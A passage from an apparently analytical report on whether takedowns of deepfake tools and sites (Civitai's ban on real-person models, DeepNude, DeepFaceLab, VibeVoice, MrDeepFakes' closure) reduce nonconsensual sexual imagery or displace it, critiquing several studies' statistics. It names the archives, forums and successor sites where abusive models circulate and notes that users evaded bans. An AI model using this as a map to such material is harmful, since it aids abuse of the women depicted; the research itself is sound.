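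It is more likely that the archive or its volunteers copied the models in bulk than that the developers moved them. Hundreds of separate developers are unlikely to have all moved within a day, and the study classes all 8,318 of the archive's entries as copies from other sites. The developers do not seem to have left Civitai either, since they published 446 harmful models there in May, almost as many as in April. Most of the copied models were still available on Civitai. The transfer was also unrelated to the ban on models of real people, which Civitai had not yet announced.

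The small fall from 451 to 446 might suggest that the May ban made no difference. In fact the count could not have detected one:

- If real people made up 3.9% of Civitai's new harmful models, as they did of the whole collection, they accounted for about 18 a month. The ban covered the last nine days of May. Stopping every such upload from 22 May would have reduced the month's total by about five.
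- The researchers collected models until May 2026, long after the deletions. A model of an actress that someone uploaded in early April 2025 and Civitai deleted in May would probably be missing from the April figure, which makes April look lower than it was.

A useful monthly count would cover only models of real people, start well before April 2025 and include models that Civitai later deleted. Models of fictional characters on the same site could serve as a control because the May ban did not apply to them, though the April rules might have affected some. Ghosh and her co-authors offer their data on paid requests as a baseline for judging later policy changes, but the data stop in January 2025 and nobody appears to have repeated the count.

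### How many copies survived

Wang and colleagues report that sites had mirrored 40.76% of the harmful models (9,760 of 23,947) from one another. This percentage should be read with care because 8,318 of the 9,760 are the archive's own entries, which are copies by definition. On the other seven sites, 1,442 of 15,629 models (9%) were labelled copies.

The second percentage, 11.99%, is the share of models that remained accessible after a ban on their original site. The paper's abstract applies it to all the harmful models in the study, but the detailed results show that it is 997 of the archive's 8,318 entries, or 4.2% of all the models. All 997 came from Civitai, which no longer hosted about 17% of the 5,728 archive entries that list it as a source.

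Cui and colleagues found a much higher figure in their study of a 4chan request board. Of the 1,451 openly sexual models that board users shared in early 2026, 98.7% came through a single archive, and 63.0% of those had disappeared from their original host at least once.

| Finding | Calculated from | Why it is hard to compare |
|---|---|---|
| 404 Media: about 10% of deleted models re-uploaded | Over 5,000 of at least 50,000 models of real people | Covers copies on one host |
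| Wang and colleagues: 11.99% still available after a ban | 997 of 8,318 archive entries | Covers harmful models of all kinds |
| Cui and colleagues: 63.0% deleted at source | About 900 of 1,430 sexual models | Covers only models that people shared on one board |

The studies' different samples may help explain the gap between 12% and 63%. In the 4chan study, 60% of the sexual models were LoRAs of particular people, the category that Civitai had banned, compared with 4% of the models in the eight-site study. People also have the most reason to share an archive link when the original is gone.

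Neither percentage measures how well deletion works, which would require starting with a list of deleted models and finding out how many are still available. Wang, Cui and their co-authors started with models that were still available and counted how many had been deleted. By that measure, an archive that had saved only one deleted model, and nothing else, would score 100%. Of the three findings in the table, only 404 Media's starts with deleted models, and it suggests that most of them did not reappear on Hugging Face.

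Some copies are easier to use than the originals were. Wang and colleagues found two companies that offered 3,930 of the harmful models to paying customers and ran them on their own servers, so customers don't need a powerful computer or to know how to install a model. About 59% of these models came from Civitai and 39% from the archive. The companies do not disclose how often people use these models.

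### Talk on 4chan

Medeiros and colleagues looked for displacement in 282,154 posts from a long-running 4chan discussion devoted to sexual deepfakes, dating from 9 June to 21 November 2025. They used software to label mentions of LoRAs, models, file-sharing services and similar resources. Mentions rose briefly in July and August, which the researchers connect with Civitai's ban, suggesting "possible displacement" of sharing onto 4chan.

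The data begin eighteen days after the ban, so they include no baseline from before it. June's count covers only 22 days, so July's total would have been 41% higher than June's even if people had mentioned resources at a constant daily rate. The missing days in June make the size of the spike uncertain, but they cannot explain why mentions fell again after August.

Mentions are also a poor measure of sharing, because the software counted posts that asked for a LoRA the same way as posts that supplied one. Only 1,241 posts in the whole collection shared a resource. An increase in mentions could therefore mean that models had become harder to find. One user wrote in July that people had been making new private LoRAs since Civitai's ban, and said they could not find LoRAs of two particular celebrities. The researchers treat the exchange as evidence of how the community adapts, and it is, but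 it also shows that the ban hindered at least one user.

People found other ways to get the models. Guides that users posted in each new thread led to a collection of 156 LoRAs of 141 famous women. By the time the researchers submitted their paper, many of the guides were no longer accessible. Material that moves to temporary links is hard to remove permanently, but it also becomes harder for newcomers to find.

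People who can't find a model can ask someone else to make the picture, but only 983 of the 26,523 requests for images or resources here (3.7%) received a reply that supplied something. The software may have missed some replies, but most requests also seem to have gone unanswered on the board that Cui and colleagues studied.

### Fewer users, or the same users elsewhere?

No published study tracks downloads of real-person models after May 2025, on Civitai or elsewhere. Wang and colleagues report an average of 23,023 downloads per model on the archive and 1,549 on Civitai. These averages use lifetime totals for harmful models of every kind, so they cannot show whether downloads rose or fell after the ban. One sexual model that does not depict a specific person has 19 million downloads, about a tenth of the archive's total.

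Without those data, the case for a real reduction depends on who downloaded the models 14.9 million times. If the downloads came mostly from people browsing a popular public site, many of those people would have stopped once the models vanished from its search results. Civitai had around 12 to 13 million visitors a month in late 2024, according to Ghosh and colleagues, so a very large audience could see the models. The ban also ended the easiest way to publish a new model of a new victim. People had been adding more than 2,000 models a month, and the archive can preserve only those that were already made.

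The case against the ban's effectiveness is that regular abusers account for much of the harm and lost little. They had their own copies, the volunteers' index and the skill to train a replacement. In the net reduction formula, d was probably low for visitors who downloaded a model out of curiosity and close to 1 for people who supply forums. How much the total fell depends on how many images each group was making, which nobody has measured. 404 Media expected the ban to hamper makers of nonconsensual images at least temporarily but doubted it would slow them for long. That seems a fair guess for the people who supply forums.

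Abusers have also come to depend less on the kind of model that Civitai banned. Training a LoRA of a person takes a set of pictures, which is one reason the old catalogue mostly depicted celebrities. Newer tools can undress or animate a person from a single photograph. Cui and colleagues estimated that 55.8% of the sexual deepfakes on the 4chan board in early 2026, and 60.3% of the videos among them, depicted people who were not celebrities. The classifier behind these figures was right about 88% of the time on a test of 100 images, so the narrow majority is uncertain.

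The ban offers these victims little protection, because an abuser does not need a published model of them. About 40% of the sexual models that users shared on the board added a type of scene or body rather than depicting a particular person. The ban does not cover such models, and an abuser can apply them to a photograph of anyone.

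## Withdrawing face-swap and voice software after release

Civitai deleted models that many of its users wanted to keep, but sometimes the maker of a tool withdraws it. The developers of DeepNude, an app that made clothed women appear naked, withdrew it in June 2019, and Microsoft withdrew the code for its speech model VibeVoice in September 2025. In 2024, GitHub acted against DeepFaceLab, a popular face-swap program whose developer wanted it to stay public.

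| | DeepNude | DeepFaceLab | VibeVoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in public before action | Under a week, or about three months | About six years | 11 days |
| Who acted | Its makers, then GitHub | GitHub | Microsoft |
| What went | The website, downloads and activations, then some copies on GitHub | Links to a deepfake forum, at GitHub's request | The speech-generation code |
| Copies documented | Hundreds of people sharing them, two successor sites | No count | One backup and one re-upload, no full count |
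| Use afterwards | Not measured | Not measured | Downloads of a smaller model that Microsoft still offers |

### DeepNude, 2019

DeepNude ran on the customer's own computer and took about 30 seconds to make a picture. The free version covered the result with a large watermark, and the $50 version put a small "fake" stamp in a corner. It worked only on women because its makers had trained it only on pictures of women.

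*The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019), a report from the detection company Deeptrace, dates the opening of the DeepNude website to 23 June 2019. On 27 June the technology site Motherboard published a critical article about the app, and within a day so many people had tried to download it that the website went offline. The makers then withdrew DeepNude, promised refunds and asked people not to share their copies. "The probability that people will misuse it is too high," they wrote, according to the BBC's *App that can remove women's clothes from images shut down*.

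Synced's *DeepFake Nudie App Goes Viral, Then Shuts Down* (2019) dates the launch to March instead. The makers said they had created the app a few months earlier and set up the website later, which may explain the difference. If the March date is right, people had much longer to make copies.

The makers counted 545,162 visits and 95,464 active users in June. Ajder and colleagues think most of that activity fell in the 24 hours around the Motherboard article. If so, most of the computers that ever had the official version got it because of the same publicity that led to its withdrawal.

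The DeepNude makers' one technical control over copies people had already downloaded was the online store from which the app fetched its trained model, 2.1 gigabytes in three files, after installation. When they shut the store, the installer alone no longer worked. But anyone who already had the model could keep using it and pass it on, and within days people were sharing packages that included it. The Register's *DeepNude's makers tried to deep-six their pervy AI app* (2019), published on 2 July, reported that hundreds of users were exchanging cracked copies of the paid version, some containing malware. One chat server devoted to the app had more than 20,000 members. Programmers had also fixed bugs and removed the "fake" stamp.

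Withdrawing DeepNude probably did not cause the cracked copies, since people crack paid software anyway, but it left the makers unable to correct anything in the versions that kept circulating. Two new websites offered a version advertised as improved, for $1 a photograph or $20 a month. On 19 July the makers, who had said they did not want to make money this way, listed the app for $30,000 and sold it to an anonymous buyer.

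GitHub announced in July that it would ban copies of DeepNude. The journalism institute Poynter (2019) reported on 15 July that the code was still available on a popular code-hosting site. In October, Quartz reported that versions still appeared to be on GitHub. GitHub had told Motherboard that it acts on abuse reports but does not proactively monitor uploads. It does not seem to have published how many copies it removed, and The Daily Dot reported that the apps kept spreading elsewhere.

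### What happens to the forks

A fork on GitHub is a copy of a project held under another user's account. If the owner of a public project deletes it, GitHub makes the oldest active public fork the new parent and attaches the other forks to it. Programmers then send their proposed changes to the new parent. If the owner makes the project private instead, the public forks stay public in a separate group. GitHub says it does this so that fork owners can keep working without interruption. Deleting a project deletes its forks only if the project was private from the start.

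The maker of a public project can't recall it. GitHub can remove forks that break its rules, but someone has to find and report them.

Removing the parent still breaks links in old tutorials and ends the original maker's improvements, though the owner of a fork may take over the work. If the owner makes the project private, it permanently loses the "stars" (a kind of bookmark) of users who can no longer see it, and GitHub warns that this affects its ranking. Newcomers also lose the maker's endorsement as a guide to which copy is safe, and some copies of DeepNude were unsafe.

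The loss of stars also complicates research, because a project that went private and came back could have far fewer stars than before even if just as many people use it.

### DeepFaceLab and GitHub's 2024 rule

DeepFaceLab, public since 2018, learns a person's face from pictures, usually video frames, and puts it on someone else in another video. Unlike DeepNude, it has well-known harmless uses. Vice linked it to a viral video based on *The Mandalorian*, an advertisement for the Belgian football association, and the satirical series *Sassy Justice*.

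*Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes roughly three ways a host can judge such a tool: by what its maker intended, what misuse has come to light, or what the tool could be used for. The third would cover most image software. GitHub mainly chose the first. In April 2024, its *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* proposed banning projects designed for or encouraging nonconsensual sexual images, while leaving general tools and research alone.

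In the public discussion of GitHub's proposal, *Add Policy on Synthetic and Manipulated Media Tools*, one user asked whether the rule covered Stable Diffusion and argued that exempting it would make the rule largely ineffective, because people commonly use it to make deepfakes. A GitHub employee replied that the rule did not cover Stable Diffusion. The employee still expected the ban to make tools set up for harm much less available to a mass audience, but neither person gave figures.

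DeepFaceLab's developer then wrote that GitHub was going to remove the project in three days. GitHub staff replied that they wanted it to stay public with a few changes, and offered more time. The main change was that projects should no longer link to sites that distribute nonconsensual sexual images, which for DeepFaceLab meant MrDeepFakes, the forum where its users gathered. The developer objected that the links led only to the forum's discussion pages, and that GitHub might remove the project a year later under a new policy anyway.

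The developer also threatened to move to another host and to sell a new face-replacement method to selected customers instead of publishing it. Selling it privately would have kept a better tool from the general public, as supporters of the rule wanted. The developer pointed out that it would also have kept the tool from people who build deepfake detectors.

Sources conflict on whether GitHub removed DeepFaceLab. *VICTORY! Microsoft's GitHub Takes Concrete Steps to Combat Image-Based Sexual Abuse*, by the American campaign group NCOSE, lists it among several projects that GitHub removed. But Ding and Suresh (2025), in *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem*, found it on GitHub with 17,200 stars in the spring of 2025, so if GitHub did remove it, it came back. That copy had been read-only since November 2024 and no longer received updates, but anyone could still download it.

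NCOSE also claims that DeepFaceLab's code is responsible for 95% of all deepfakes, which is hard to believe for 2024, when people could already make sexual deepfakes with Stable Diffusion and thousands of add-ons.

There is no proper before-and-after count for the rule. In a letter written before it took effect, NCOSE (2024) reported 20% more "nudification" projects on GitHub than in May 2023. Ding and Suresh searched for "deepfake" about a year after the rule and got 7,200 results. They describe most of these as made for sexual content, though the word must also match software for detecting deepfakes. The two searches used different terms, so their counts can't be compared directly. Ding and Suresh argue, plausibly but without measuring it, that new projects appear as quickly as hosts remove old ones.

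Removing the forum links may have mattered more than it seems, because a beginner could go from a YouTube tutorial to the program to a site full of sexual deepfakes in two clicks. *Studying the Online Deepfake Community* (Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) sampled 30 deepfake tutorials on YouTube and found that 17 linked to the GitHub page of DeepFaceLab or a related program, DeepFaceLive. Those 17 videos had about 4.2 million views, 87% of the sample's total. DeepFaceLab's page linked to the forum eight times. Beginners had little help elsewhere, as the study found only 15 questions about DeepFaceLab on Stack Overflow, where programmers usually ask such questions, and only six had answers. Nobody seems to have checked whether fewer beginners reached the forum after GitHub objected to the links.

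### VibeVoice, 2025

Microsoft released the speech model VibeVoice on 25 August, according to its project page (*VibeVoice*, 2025). The model could produce up to 90 minutes of conversation between as many as four speakers. On 5 September Microsoft announced that people had used it in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent", but did not describe the misuse or its extent.

In an earlier version of its statement, Microsoft (2025) said it had disabled the project until it was confident that "out-of-scope use is no longer possible". Nobody could meet that condition, because people had already been downloading the software for 11 days. In the current version, Microsoft says only that it removed the speech-generation code.

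Volunteers had made a public backup by 4 September, a day before the statement. The larger of the two original speech models is no longer on Microsoft's list, but it is available on Hugging Face in a form adapted to a widely used software library, which arguably makes it easier for programmers to use than the version Microsoft released.

Microsoft withdrew only part of *VibeVoice*. Its Hugging Face collection still includes the smaller original model, which showed 35,100 downloads in early 2026, and a newer model for live speech, which showed 649,000. Microsoft released the newer model three months after the withdrawal. Microsoft says the newer model has a set of ready-made voices, so it may be less useful for impersonating a particular person.

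The download figures are weak evidence of misuse, because most people who download a research model presumably have ordinary reasons, and *Moderating Model Marketplaces* found it unclear what Hugging Face counts as a download. They do show that people could still download from an official source after the partial withdrawal. Anyone who wanted to use the smaller model needed only the missing code, which the backup provided. Microsoft did not publish how much misuse it had found, so there is no baseline for judging whether the withdrawal reduced it.

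### Does withdrawal slow anyone down?

Good evidence on supply supports the view that withdrawal is pointless. Working copies of both DeepNude and VibeVoice were public within days, and the DeepNude copies were arguably better than the original. Withdrawal delayed a skilled or determined user by an evening at most.

The other view is that withdrawal slows newcomers. The evidence for this is indirect, and the effect depends on what was already stopping them. Face-swapping programs were easy to get. Han, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*, read 1,229 posts from guides and tutorials and identified three main obstacles: enough pictures of the target's face, skill with the software, and a powerful computer. Questions and advice about creation tools made up 57% of the forum's threads. In 2019, one commercial service that did the work for customers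 still needed 250 photographs and two days.

Removing DeepFaceLab's code would have added a fourth, smaller obstacle to these three. Withdrawing technical support could do more. Han and colleagues cite interviews with the developers of another face-swap tool, who thought refusing support to people making pornography was their best means of control. Under its current rule, GitHub considers the kind of support maintainers provide when judging a project, along with the project's marketing, documentation and links.

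DeepNude needed only one photograph and no skill, so withdrawing it should have made more difference to beginners. Once the official site had gone, they had to find a copy, risk malware, or pay one of the successor sites. Some of the people who had come out of curiosity after reading the news must have given up. But interest would also have faded as the story did, and nobody measured use after June 2019, so the effect of the withdrawal can't be separated from that loss of interest.

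A useful study would have counted working download links, installations from forks and first-time requests for help before and after each withdrawal. It would also have counted abusive images made with other tools. Fewer people using old face-swap code such as DeepFaceLab in 2026 would not show that withdrawal had worked, because they may have switched to something easier, and the total number of sexual deepfakes could still have risen. By late 2025, according to Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, anyone with an internet connection and a single photograph could make a fake nude. Ten leading nudification websites together received more than 10 million visits that October, about 18 times as many as DeepNude had in June 2019.

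The spread of these easier tools also makes a late withdrawal less effective. In 2019, a beginner who lost access to DeepNude had few substitutes, so d, the share of blocked misuse that continues elsewhere, could have been well below 1 for a while. A beginner who lost access to DeepFaceLab in 2024 could have used a website that took less work. Withdrawing the first easy tool of its kind before many people have it seems most likely to reduce misuse overall, but DeepNude's makers withdrew it only after the rush of downloads had begun.

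The two sites that replaced DeepNude had customers upload a photograph and pay for the result. This was easier than using a cracked copy of the software, but customers never received the software, so they could not pass it on if a site closed.

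## The closure of MrDeepFakes, 2025

Withdrawing a tool does not remove the websites where people post what they made with it. The best known of these, MrDeepFakes, closed in May 2025, a week after the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act. Two researchers at Princeton University then counted posts on three other sites to see whether the two events had reduced this kind of abuse or moved it to other sites. Posting rose on all three, but it is hard to say how much of the rise was related to the closure.

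### From a banned forum to a marketplace

MrDeepFakes itself resulted from displacement. In February 2018, Reddit banned r/deepfakes, the forum where people had first shared face-swap videos. MrDeepFakes opened eight days later, according to Timmerman and colleagues. Other large platforms, including Twitter and Discord, removed deepfake groups around the same time, and many members came to see the new site as the only place left to learn.

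From the start of 2020 to August 2021, the new site's forum averaged 724.5 posts a month, about 9.5% of what r/deepfakes had received in January 2018, its busiest month. This drop may overstate the effect of the Reddit ban, because January 2018 was the height of a craze that would probably have faded anyway, and the count leaves out a busy Russian-language group on Telegram.

The site grew quickly from 2021, as public interest in deepfakes rose. When Han and colleagues collected its public records in October and November 2023, it had 42,986 videos of about 3,800 people, with more than 1.5 billion views. Of the 1,942 people who appeared most often, 95.3% were women. The rules allowed only celebrities, but 14% of this group fell far below the site's own threshold for fame. Buyers could also commission a video, at an average advertised price of $87.50. Only 1,880 accounts had uploaded anything,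 and 657 of them supplied over 95% of the videos.

The forum may have mattered more than the videos. Members answered four in five of the 3,256 question threads, typically within a few hours, and accounts less than 45 days old had started 39% of those threads. Members also helped one another get round safeguards elsewhere. In May 2022 Google banned training deepfakes on Colab, its service for running code on Google's computers. Members complained that their jobs kept stopping, and others soon shared ways to continue. Han and colleagues still think such bans make producing deepfakes hard enough to turn some people away. If they are right, closing the forum should have made other companies' safeguards work a little better, but nobody could detect that effect by counting posts on other sites.

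### Why it closed

The operators of MrDeepFakes announced on its homepage on 5 May that a "critical service provider" had withdrawn permanently and that lost data made it impossible to continue, according to NPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025). They added that they would not relaunch the site. 404 Media's *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet* reported that the provider's identity and motive were unknown.

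The House had voted on 28 April, so a provider's worry about the new law could explain the closure. But CBC's *Canadian pharmacist's double life* (2025) reports that journalists had also spent several weeks emailing a man they had identified as central to running the site. Losing anonymity would be reason enough to stop, whatever the provider did. The law may also have influenced the people behind the site. Han and colleagues recorded that in February 2024 a staff member, asked by forum members about a possible federal ban, said a ban would let him or her quit without feeling bad about it.

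Nobody has established which of these factors mattered most, so the closure can't be counted as a success for the law. It wasn't a police operation either, since nobody had seized the site or announced an arrest.

### Estimating what would have happened anyway

The Princeton study, *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* by Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro, covers 48 weeks from November 2024 to September 2025, of which 23 came after the House vote. The researchers used three sites that already hosted sexual deepfakes, and withheld the names of two:

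- Site A is a large forum for sexual pictures and videos. One of its 32 sections is for AI fakes of people who meet a test of fame.
- Site B is an image-sharing site with 68 categories. The researchers examined three of them: AI-generated images, fakes and celebrities.
- 4chan has 13 adult boards, one of which is for requests. In a random sample of 1,000 opening posts from that board, 86.1% asked for a sexual deepfake. Most of the targets seemed to be private individuals, such as girlfriends, coworkers and classmates.

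For each section they studied, the researchers built a synthetic control of the kind described earlier. Here it is a weighted average of other sections on the same site, ones not devoted to deepfakes:

Ŷₜ = w₁Y₁ₜ + w₂Y₂ₜ + … + wⱼYⱼₜ

Y₁ₜ is the number of posts in the first comparison section in week t, and the other comparison sections are numbered the same way. The weights w are zero or more and add up to 1. Software chooses the weights that make Ŷ follow the deepfake section as closely as possible in the weeks before the event, then keeps them fixed.

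Suppose, with invented numbers, that a deepfake section received 100, 110 and 120 posts in three successive weeks. One comparison section received 80, 90 and 100, and another received 120, 130 and 140. The average of the two comparison sections matches the deepfake section in all three weeks, so it serves as the control. If the comparison sections receive 110 and 150 posts the next week, the control is 130. If the deepfake section receives 180, the estimated effect is 50 extra posts that week.

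This method works only if the event does not affect the comparison sections and nothing else affects the deepfake section differently from them. Most of this study's problems come from the second condition.

### The placebo test

To check whether a gap was more than noise, the researchers ran placebo tests on the comparison sections. For every section, real or placebo, they calculated the same ratio:

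ratio = average squared gap after the event ÷ average squared gap before it

Dividing by the earlier gap adjusts for sections whose controls never matched them well, which would show large gaps regardless of the event. The researchers then ranked the deepfake section among the comparison sections. The p-value is its rank divided by the number of sections ranked, and is roughly the chance of ranking that high if the event had no effect.

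The smallest possible p-value is therefore one divided by the number of sections. After the researchers dropped boards with too little activity or a poor match, 4chan had only nine comparison boards. With the request board that makes ten, so the p-value could not go below 0.100 however much requests rose. Reaching the usual threshold of 0.05 takes at least 20 sections. The study marks the 4chan result as significant because it reached the minimum, which still leaves a one in ten chance of a false alarm. This is a more lenient standard than the study applies to the other two sites.

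### What the researchers found

The table gives the average weekly difference between each section and its control, starting on 28 April 2025, the day of the House vote. Newly active contributors are people who had not posted there in the previous two months. 4chan's users are anonymous, so the researchers could not count them.

| Section | Counted each week | Difference from control | Rank | p-value |
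|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site A, AI fakes | Posts | +737.1 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Site A, AI fakes | Newly active contributors | +111.2 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Site B, AI-generated | Posts | +102.7 | 1st of 51 | 0.020 |
| Site B, AI-generated | Newly active contributors | +11.1 | 1st of 56 | 0.018 |
| Site B, fakes | Posts | +17.0 | 23rd of 43 | 0.535 |
| Site B, celebrities | Posts | −64.8 | 8th of 48 | 0.167 |
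| 4chan, requests | Posts | +3,294.2 | 1st of 10 | 0.100 |

These gains vary a lot relative to each section's average posting volume. Site A's fakes section averaged roughly 1,500 posts a week over the whole study, so its gain of 737 is about half the average. The 4chan gain is about a third of that board's average, and the Site B gain about a ninth.

The 4chan number also overstates the increase in requests, because it includes replies. The board had nearly 12 posts per thread, so 3,294 extra posts a week are about 280 extra threads. If 86.1% of those threads opened with a request for a deepfake, requests rose by around 240 a week.

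Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the pressure mainly moved activity between platforms and did not suppress it. The results do rule out a visible fall in posting across these three sites, which supporters of the law might have hoped for. It is less clear whether any activity moved between platforms.

### Other explanations

Site A's fakes section began to rise above the control in mid-March 2025, and the gap was clear by mid-April, before the House had voted and while MrDeepFakes was still open. That is too early for either event to have started the rise. The researchers suggest that users may have been anticipating the law, or reacting to Britain's Online Safety Act, which required sites to complete a risk assessment by 16 March. When they reran the analysis with that date as the start, the average gain rose slightly, from 737.1 to 762.7 posts a week.

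They take this as a sign that the result is robust, but it looks more like evidence that the closure did not cause the rise. If the rise had begun only on 28 April, adding six earlier weeks with no gap would have pulled the average down to about 585. The two averages are not perfectly comparable, because the software chose new weights for the second run. The ratio used in the placebo test also rose eightfold, from 79.1 to 634.9, as one would expect if the control had fitted well until mid-March and badly afterwards. It's also hard to see why people expecting a ban on publishing deepfakes would publish more of them.

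4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April and came back three days before the vote. Activity on the request board was below its control before the outage and rose above it after 28 April. The comparison boards were offline too, so the control accounts for some of the outage's effect. But boards may recover at different speeds, and people who had been unable to request pictures for eleven days may have returned with a backlog. Some of them may have tried Site A in the meantime.

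The vote and the closure were also only a week apart, so the study can't separate their effects, which might have been opposite. A closure sends people elsewhere, while a criminal law may frighten some into stopping. A gain of 700 posts, for example, could be due entirely to the closure, or the closure could have added 900 while the law prevented 200. Civitai's ban on models of real people, announced on 22 May, fell in the same period.

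The most serious rival explanation is the general boom in AI tools. Image and video generators improved quickly in 2025, which would increase posting in a section for AI fakes but have little effect on a section for, say, ordinary photographs from Instagram. The control is made up of sections like the Instagram one, so it can't correct for the boom, and the method attributes the whole difference to the events of late April and early May.

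Site B's results fit the boom better than they fit displacement. People who had posted fake videos of actresses on MrDeepFakes would most likely have used Site B's "fakes" and "celebrities" categories, and neither rose significantly. The category that rose covers AI-generated images in general, which need not show a real person. Some uploaders may also have changed labels, since Site B lets them choose their own and the celebrities category dipped. A better control would have been AI pornography of invented people, which grows with new tools but does not shrink when a deepfake site closes.

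### Growth as well as displacement

Site A's gain was also far too large for MrDeepFakes' old uploaders to explain. MrDeepFakes had 48,734 posts, according to the Princeton study, which cites Han and colleagues. The forum's oldest post dates from 15 February 2018, about 300 weeks before Han and colleagues finished collecting data in November 2023. That averages about 160 posts a week, less than a quarter of Site A's weekly gain.

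That comparison is rough. Han and colleagues counted 42,986 videos and 43,350 forum posts, which together come to about 290 a week. The site was also growing, so a lifetime average understates how busy it was at the end. CBC reported that it had more than two billion total views by May 2025, about a third more than 18 months earlier. Even if half of all the videos had been uploaded in the final year of the count, that would be only about 410 a week. But a post on Site A may be a single picture that took a minute to make, while many of the MrDeepFakes videos took days.

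The number of new posters on Site A also suggests that most of them had reasons other than the closure to begin. A gain of 111.2 newly active contributors a week over 23 weeks comes to more than 2,500, but only 1,880 accounts had ever uploaded a video to MrDeepFakes by late 2023. Some contributors may be counted twice, if they stopped for two months and came back. MrDeepFakes also had more than 650,000 registered users when it closed, and some who had only watched there may have started posting on Site A.

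Site A's fakes section was growing very fast in any case, with about 72% of all its posts dating from the roughly one-year study period. The Princeton researchers also point out that all three sites recorded more activity in that year than MrDeepFakes did in its seven-year lifetime, though their figures for MrDeepFakes stop about 18 months before it closed.

If the closure had caused the entire gain on Site A, d in the net reduction formula would be far above 1, meaning that each post blocked on MrDeepFakes led to several elsewhere. Publicity about a closure can bring in newcomers, but it is unlikely to bring in that many. More likely, Site A was already growing fast and also gained some displaced users. In that case the closure may even have prevented a few hundred posts a week, a reduction that Site A's growth would easily have hidden.

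The best way to find out whether creators moved to other sites would be to trace the 657 accounts that supplied nearly all the videos. Many advertised under a public name and took commissions, so researchers could have searched for the same names or styles elsewhere before and after May 2025. No such study seems to exist. The 4chan request board is poor evidence of such a move because most of its targets are private individuals, whereas MrDeepFakes mainly hosted videos of celebrities.

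### Police action against denial-of-service sites

Police action against "booter" sites, which sell denial-of-service attacks for a few dollars a month, produced better data. These attacks flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized the domain names of 48 booters, about half of those operating, and on 5 May 2023 police seized those of 11 booters, nine of which they had seized before. Police also arrested several operators and bought search advertisements warning that such attacks are illegal. Britain's National Crime Agency set up fake booter sites and told people who registered that they were dealing with the police.

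Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing the Aftermath* that 23 of the 48 booters in the first wave never returned. The other 25 came back under new names, half of them within 19 hours, but they drew 80–90% less traffic than before. All 11 in the second wave returned, usually within two days.

The 80–90% loss of traffic after the booter seizures can't be compared directly with the Princeton results, which count posts on other deepfake sites. The loss of traffic is an on-tool effect, and by that measure the closure of MrDeepFakes was more effective, since the site lost all of its visitors. The counterpart to posts on other deepfake sites is the number of denial-of-service attacks worldwide. Vu and colleagues counted these in four ways, including with decoy machines that record attacks and with the booters' own published totals. Attacks fell by 20–40% after the first wave of seizures,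 recovered within about six weeks, and barely changed after the second wave. Part of the first fall may be due to Christmas, when attacks often decline.

The seizures still achieved something the closure did not, a clear if brief fall in the total. Several differences might explain it:

- The FBI removed about half of the booter market in one day. MrDeepFakes was a single site, and each of the two unnamed sites already had more deepfake posts and more contributors.
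- Booter customers had to find the new address, register again and trust that the site was not a police trap. Anyone could look at Site B without registering, and an account on Site A was free.
- Police were visibly involved. On a popular hacking forum, users became more worried about arrest than they had been five years earlier. The Princeton researchers found no sign that anyone was removing deepfakes from the three sites they studied.

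Measurement may also account for part of the difference. Vu and colleagues had attack records going back to July 2021, so they could allow for seasonal changes and the existing trend when they examined the weeks after each wave. The Princeton study had 25 weeks of data from before the vote. It counted the deepfakes people posted or requested on three sites but not how many they made, so a six-week dip in production could have gone unnoticed.

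In the booter market, the recovery came mostly from small new sites, while the two largest, which claimed more than half of all attacks, survived both waves of takedowns. Deepfake sites that ignore removal requests could survive in the same way. Site A has no formal process for requesting removals and spreads its operations over several internet companies, so losing one provider, which apparently stopped MrDeepFakes, would be unlikely to stop it.

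In June 2026, American authorities seized the domain names of two sites that posted deepfakes of famous women, using powers in the Take It Down Act, according to Malwarebytes' *Deepfake posting sites depicting famous women taken down by feds* (2026). Booter operators could often buy new domain names within hours of a police seizure, so the traffic of any successor sites would be worth measuring, along with posting on Site A and its rivals. The Princeton data end in September 2025, so a new count would need a baseline closer to the seizure.

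## Reporting and removing individual images

Seizing a domain name cuts off a whole site, but most victims want particular pictures removed from sites that will stay open. They have to find each picture, report it and hope that the site takes it down. The clearest evidence on whether this works comes from an experiment that University of Michigan researchers ran on X in 2024. At the time, no federal law required American platforms to remove such pictures.

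### Fifty pictures on X

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, compared two of X's reporting forms. One is for nudity posted without the subject's consent, which X's own rules prohibit. The other is for copyright complaints under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law.

The team generated nude pictures of five women who do not exist. Ten new accounts each posted all five pictures, making 50 posts. The team then waited at least ten days, in case X found the pictures by itself, and reported the posts from five of the accounts as nonconsensual nudity. A week later it reported the other five accounts' posts as copyright infringement. The team sent each report from an account in the name of the woman pictured and asked X to remove the picture immediately. In the nudity reports the team claimed that the picture showed her, and in the copyright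 reports that she owned it.

| | Copyright reports | Nudity reports |
|---|---|---|
| Posts reported | 25 | 25 |
| Posts X removed within three weeks | 25 | 0 |
| Time to removal | About 13 to 25 hours, 20.3 on average | None removed |
| Accounts that had posted the pictures | All five temporarily suspended | No action against any |

X seems to have handled the copyright reports in batches, since it removed all the copies of one woman's picture within minutes of each other, so the 25 removals were not 25 separate decisions. But even if X made only five decisions for each type of report, removing five out of five for one type and none out of five for the other would happen by chance only about once in 250 tries.

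The researchers ran each picture through facial recognition software and several reverse image searches to check that it did not resemble a real person. They chose X over Reddit partly because Reddit relies on volunteer moderators, who would have had to look at the pictures. They did nothing to promote the posts, which averaged eight views each. The university's review board did not regulate the study because it technically involved no human subjects, which the researchers cite as a limitation of relying on such boards. They also had to file 25 copyright notices for people who did not exist, but argued that this made little difference to a company that receives over 150,000 notices a year.

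These precautions limit how widely the result applies a little. X might respond differently to a picture that thousands of people have seen. All five invented women were young and white, so X might also respond differently to a picture of a man, or of a woman who isn't white.

### Why the copyright form worked

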